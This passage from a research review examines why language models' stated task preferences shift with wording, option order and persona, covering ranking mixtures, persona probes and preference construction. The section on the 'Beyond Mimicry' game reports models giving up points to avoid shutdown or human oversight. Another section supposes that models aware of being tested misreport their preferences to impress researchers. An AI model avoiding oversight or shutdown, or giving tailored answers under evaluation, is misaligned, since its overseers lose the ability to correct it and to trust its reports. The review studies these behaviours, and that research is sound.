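The tendency to agree with statements matters less for pairwise forced choices, which contain no statement to agree with. It could still distort ratings of how much a model would enjoy a task and answers to questionnaires like the one Tagliabue and Dung used. Reversed items, such as "I would find this task tedious", would help detect it.

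A larger difference is that developers train models to avoid taking sides in politics, so a forced political answer may conflict with that training. Choosing between debugging a program and writing a poem usually does not. The very high rates of invalid answers on the Political Compass Test are therefore a poor guide to how often models would decline to choose between ordinary tasks. They are more relevant to choices between two harmful tasks, or to questions about a model's own situation, where training may also discourage an answer.

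An advantage of opinion surveys is that researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real populations. They have no such reference for how much a model should like sorting a list, but they can give a task choice a direct consequence by having the model do the task it picked.

Opinions are harder to test through behavior. According to the review by Didenko and colleagues, Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their choices in a donation task. Slama and colleagues found much closer agreement, but they asked models about specific entities and then about donations to those same entities. Having a model do the task it chose is a similarly direct test, though the results may differ from those of a hypothetical choice, as they did for decisions about permission in *DelegationBench*.

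The bias toward not acting could affect the zero point in activity tests, which is often set by the option "Do nothing". If a model favors inaction in itself, that option will score too high, and some tasks will look disliked when they are not. The effect may be small, because the dilemmas concerned people's decisions rather than the model's own work, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing. A researcher could check by wording the same opt-out as inaction ("Do nothing") and as an action ("End the session"), then comparing how the other tasks score relative to each version.

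## Explanations of why the choices shift

A model's choices may shift because noise disturbs a single ranking of activities, because the model has several rankings, because the preference belongs to the character it is playing, or because it has no preference until someone asks. More than one explanation may apply to the same model, which could rank harmful tasks firmly below harmless ones but have no settled preference between two kinds of office work. The explanations also imply different remedies. Averaging over many wordings recovers a ranking disturbed by noise, but if the model had no ranking, the average reflects only the wordings tested.

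### One ranking plus noise

The simplest explanation, which most scoring methods assume, is that the value a language model places on an option varies randomly. In the statistical model of Mazeika and colleagues, each option has a fixed average value, and its value on each occasion is drawn at random from a bell curve around that average. A small disturbance can reverse a choice only when the two options' averages are close, so shifts should cluster among near-ties, as Buchanan and Foster found for option order. Shifts should also become rarer as language models improve and their preferences become clearer.

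Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose among 500 outcomes and found that more capable models chose more consistently. The share of triplets that formed intransitive cycles fell steeply as scores on a test of general knowledge rose, and it was below 1 percent for the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option that had scored highest in their earlier choices more than 60 percent of the time.

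Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with tasks that the models had to perform. On the question set, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67). Without the six models whose position bias was 200 Elo points or more, the correlation was still −0.60, but the rank correlation (−0.43) was no longer significant. On occupational tasks, the correlation shrank to −0.25 when the researchers excluded the seven most biased models. Only 13 models remained, and the 95 percent confidence interval, about −0.70 to 0.35, is too wide to confirm a trend or rule one out.

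The results for preference strength are better evidence because strength was calculated after removing position bias. More capable models tended to have stronger preferences, both among questions (r = 0.51) and among occupational tasks (r = 0.55).

But a model can have few cycles under each wording and still rank the options differently when the wording changes. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted "put first" as an instruction to sort alphabetically, its answers were almost perfectly consistent. So all four explanations are compatible with better models having fewer cycles.

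Mazeika and colleagues also argue that order effects are how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. For many models, averaging over both orders made the fitted scores better at predicting other choices, which the researchers regard as strong evidence that always answering "A" is a learned strategy.

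The example fits a near-tie well, but the better predictions don't show that the strategy is learned, because averaging removes a constant tilt toward "A" whether the model learned it as a sign of indifference or acquired it by accident. Some biases are also too large to be explained by indifference. Llama 3.3 70B's bias of 964 Elo points would outweigh a preference of several hundred points for one job over another.

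Random noise also wouldn't push choices consistently in one direction, yet mentioning a welfare team moved all three Claude models in Anthropic's comparison toward the welfare change. A model with a single ranking could still shift this way if the mention changed the question. That explanation is reasonable for different framings, but not for paraphrases that consistently favor one option.

### Several rankings

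Choices can form a cycle even if every ranking behind them is consistent. Suppose that a third of a model's answers follow each of these rankings:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debug a program | Write a poem | Plan a trip |
| 2 | Write a poem | Plan a trip | Debug a program |
| 3 | Plan a trip | Debug a program | Write a poem |

Debugging beats the poem in rankings 1 and 3, the poem beats the trip in 1 and 2, and the trip beats debugging in 2 and 3. Each of these preferences holds two thirds of the time, and together they form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785.

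Chawla and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical model with up to five rankings. For each answer, the model draws ranking *k* with probability w_k. It then either tosses a fair coin, with probability c_k, or follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that ranking's scores:

P(A chosen over B) = sum over k of w_k × [c_k/2 + (1 − c_k) × e^(a_k) / (e^(a_k) + e^(b_k))]

They tested it by hiding all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, predicting them from the remaining pairs, and repeating this for each fifth. In most combinations of language model and task, several rankings predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

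The number of rankings needed varied by model and task. On moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 equally common rankings, out of a maximum of five, while Gemma 4 31B needed one. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B needed 3.1.

An extra ranking can come from confusion about a fact rather than from a different set of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 US cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. A model that sometimes misjudges how long a task will take could produce two rankings of activities in the same way.

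The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. In 8 of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, although the researchers' separate test had rejected any single ranking with independent noise, even with wording and order fixed. One possible explanation is that a model compares different pairs on different grounds, for instance judging two similar jokes by their wording and two dissimilar ones by their subject. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated between options.

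Several rankings can explain the effects of wording only if the wording changes how often each ranking applies. Suppose a model picks debugging over the poem 90 percent of the time under one ranking and 20 percent under another. If the first ranking applies to 70 percent of answers, the model picks debugging 69 percent of the time. If a new wording cuts that share to 30 percent, the model picks debugging 41 percent of the time, although neither ranking has changed. Chawla and colleagues pooled their four wordings before fitting the rankings, so they did not test whether wording has this effect.

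They also don't claim that a language model literally stores several rankings. A model that answers with a single letter computes a probability for each letter, and the only random step is drawing the letter, so it can't first pick a ranking at random. If a model reasons in writing first, a chance word early in its reasoning can lead it to weigh different considerations and so choose by a different ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest sorting the reasoning by topic, which could show whether different lines of reasoning go with different rankings.

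### The character the model is playing

Developers train a model to write as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it write as a different character. One explanation for the shifts is that preferences belong to the character, so rewording a prompt changes the model's choices to the extent that the new wording suggests a different character.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal basis of task preferences in two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They fitted scores to each model's pairwise choices among thousands of tasks and trained a probe to predict a task's score from the model's internal activity as it finishes reading the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were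 still 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe on a model that only encodes text did worse, which suggests that the signal contains more than a description of the task.

The probe's predictions also changed with the prompt. When the prompt included a sentence such as "You adore cheese", changes in the predictions for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character a love or a dislike of some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma, the task on that subject had the largest change in predicted score among 50 tasks.

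Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. The characters' rankings correlated with the default assistant's at about −0.15 to 0.45, far below the 0.73 to 0.89 that Anthropic found between most of its wordings for Claude Mythos Preview. By contrast, adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt barely changed Gemma's ranking, with a correlation of 0.975. Preferences therefore seem to stay the same when a prompt doesn't change the character.

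The characters also shared part of the internal signal. The sadist's ranking correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the sadist's ranking with a weak positive correlation of 0.24. A probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative correlation. In all 42 ordered pairs of characters, the probe trained on one predicted the other's ranking better than the similarity of their rankings would explain.

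In Gemma, the signal both predicts and affects choices. When the researchers strengthened it on one task's words and weakened it on the other's, the share of choices for the first task rose to about 99 percent. Reversing the change cut the share to about 1 percent, and a random change of the same size had no effect. The same method did not work on Qwen.

The character prompts state which tasks the character likes, so the model may simply be following instructions. But Gilg and colleagues could make the sadist choose harmless tasks, against the prompt's instructions, by strengthening the signal on those tasks. This is good evidence that the signal reflects more than obedience to the prompt. It does not show that a small rewording, which describes no character, works through the same signal.

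The sharing between characters has limits. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe had almost no predictive value for the sadist (−0.10), and the sadist's probe had almost none for the assistant (0.05). In Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe did work for characters created by training. How much two characters share may depend on the model or on how researchers create the characters.

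This explanation fits open invitations particularly well. "You have some free time" may suggest a character with interests of its own, while "Write about anything you want" may suggest an essayist. Kwon and Zou's texts changed when they removed the markers that cast the model as an assistant, which also supports this explanation. But it doesn't explain the effects of option order well, since swapping A and B doesn't suggest a different character.

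### Preferences formed in answering

Psychologists have an explanation for similar shifts in people. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet gave a high chance of a small prize, such as a nearly certain $4, and the other gave a lower chance of a larger prize, such as a 33 percent chance of $16. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. They seemed to start from the size of the prize when naming a price, but gave more weight to the odds when choosing.

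Random error would have produced reversals in both directions, but most went the same way. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked instead of looking up a stored one, and that the question influences which features they consider. If this is also true of language models, answers should be stable within one method and differ systematically between methods, even after many repeats. Hung's finding that most differences between models' profiles depend on the instrument fits this prediction.

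*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found little coherence in language models' choices. The researchers told eight models to maximize their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, which earned that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or human oversight. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked 50 times at each level. A model with a coherent preference should give up points more often as the intensity rises.

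| Result | Combinations of model and scenario |
|---|---|
| Smooth, large change with intensity | 1 |
| Clear change, usually a sharp switch | 4 |
| Weak or irregular change | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

Only 5 of the 48 combinations, those in the first two rows, met the researchers' standard for coherence. For free time, three models showed a weak or irregular change and five showed no trade-off.

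These results are weaker evidence against stable preferences than they look. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's choices did not vary with intensity. A model that always takes three points is consistent and is following the prompt. It may value the points, or obeying the instruction, more than an hour of free time.

The standard for coherence was also strict, because the rate of choosing 3 had to move in one direction across all 11 levels without a reversal. With 50 answers per level, a model whose true rate fell steadily from 100 percent to 0 would still have about a 60 percent chance of a reversal through sampling alone. GPT-4o's response to possible deletion ranged from 0 to 100 percent, but the researchers classified it as weak because it was irregular.

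In a more informative follow-up test, Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence saying that this was the final round, which removed any reason to avoid a penalty in order to earn points later. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o became much more averse to human oversight, giving up points to avoid it at an intensity of about 4 instead of 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often. If these models had been protecting future points, the added sentence should have had the opposite effect. The shifts are consistent with a constructed preference, although the test had only ten answers per level.

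The probes are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. Gilg and colleagues read the signal from prompts that contained a single task and no question about preferences, and it still predicted later choices. So something relevant to the choice exists before the model is asked to choose. But it may be only one input to the choice. People in the betting experiments also knew that they liked money and disliked risk before they were asked, and the question still affected how they combined the two.

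### Noticing the test

Recent models often recognize when someone is testing them. A model that recognizes a test may give the answer the researchers seem to want, so a rewording that makes the test more or less obvious may change its choices. This could happen under any of the four explanations.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons to worry less that models' suspicion of a test affected their results. The models have to work on the task they choose, so the choice has a consequence whether or not they suspect a test. Most of the choices also have no obvious right answer, unlike those in a test of dishonesty or skill.

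The second reason is persuasive for a choice between explaining fungi and comparing two laptops, but less so for obscene questions, which a model may avoid because it expects disapproval. A model can also try to make an impression without knowing a right answer. If it takes "Write about anything you want" as a test of its depth, a contemplative essay is a sensible response. The occupational prompt even includes a statement that someone would "like to know" which task the model would prefer.

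This design therefore guards against misreporting less well than the economic experiments that inspired it, where people lose money if they misreport what they want. A model that picks the impressive task instead of the one it would otherwise choose loses something only if it already cares which task it does, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

A better check would hide the choice in ordinary work. Researchers could give an agent a queue of support tickets, without mentioning preferences, and record which it handles first when urgency and difficulty are equal. If the order matched the agent's answers in forced-choice tests, awareness of being tested probably didn't cause those answers.

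### Observations that would separate the explanations

Many of the existing results fit more than one explanation because researchers collected them for other purposes. These tests would give different results depending on which explanation is right:

| Test | One ranking plus noise | Several rankings | Character | Formed in answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase questions about options with a large, stable lead | Almost no reversals | Reversals where the rankings disagree | Reversals if the wording suggests another character | Reversals toward whatever the wording emphasizes |
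| Predict the answers to a new wording | The old ranking works | The old rankings work in new proportions | The suggested character's ranking works | No earlier ranking works well |
| Specify the same character in every prompt | Shifts stay the same | Shifts shrink only if the character selects a ranking | Shifts largely disappear | Shifts remain |

The second test may be possible with existing data, because Blumer and colleagues asked about every pair of names under many wordings. Researchers could fit one or more rankings to the choices made under most of the wordings, then try to predict the choices under the rest. The same analysis for activities would need new data, preferably on harmless tasks, because nearly every explanation predicts that a model will keep rejecting sabotage.

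Probes that score tasks from a model's internal activations could help explain shifts that the choices alone cannot explain. If a paraphrase changes a model's choice and the probe scores for the two tasks change with it, the wording has affected how the model evaluates the tasks. If the scores stay the same, the wording has acted at a later step, such as the choice of a letter. Swapping the options is a useful comparison because a pure position bias should change the answer but not the scores. Gilg and colleagues' probes work on models with public weights, so researchers could run this test without a developer's help.
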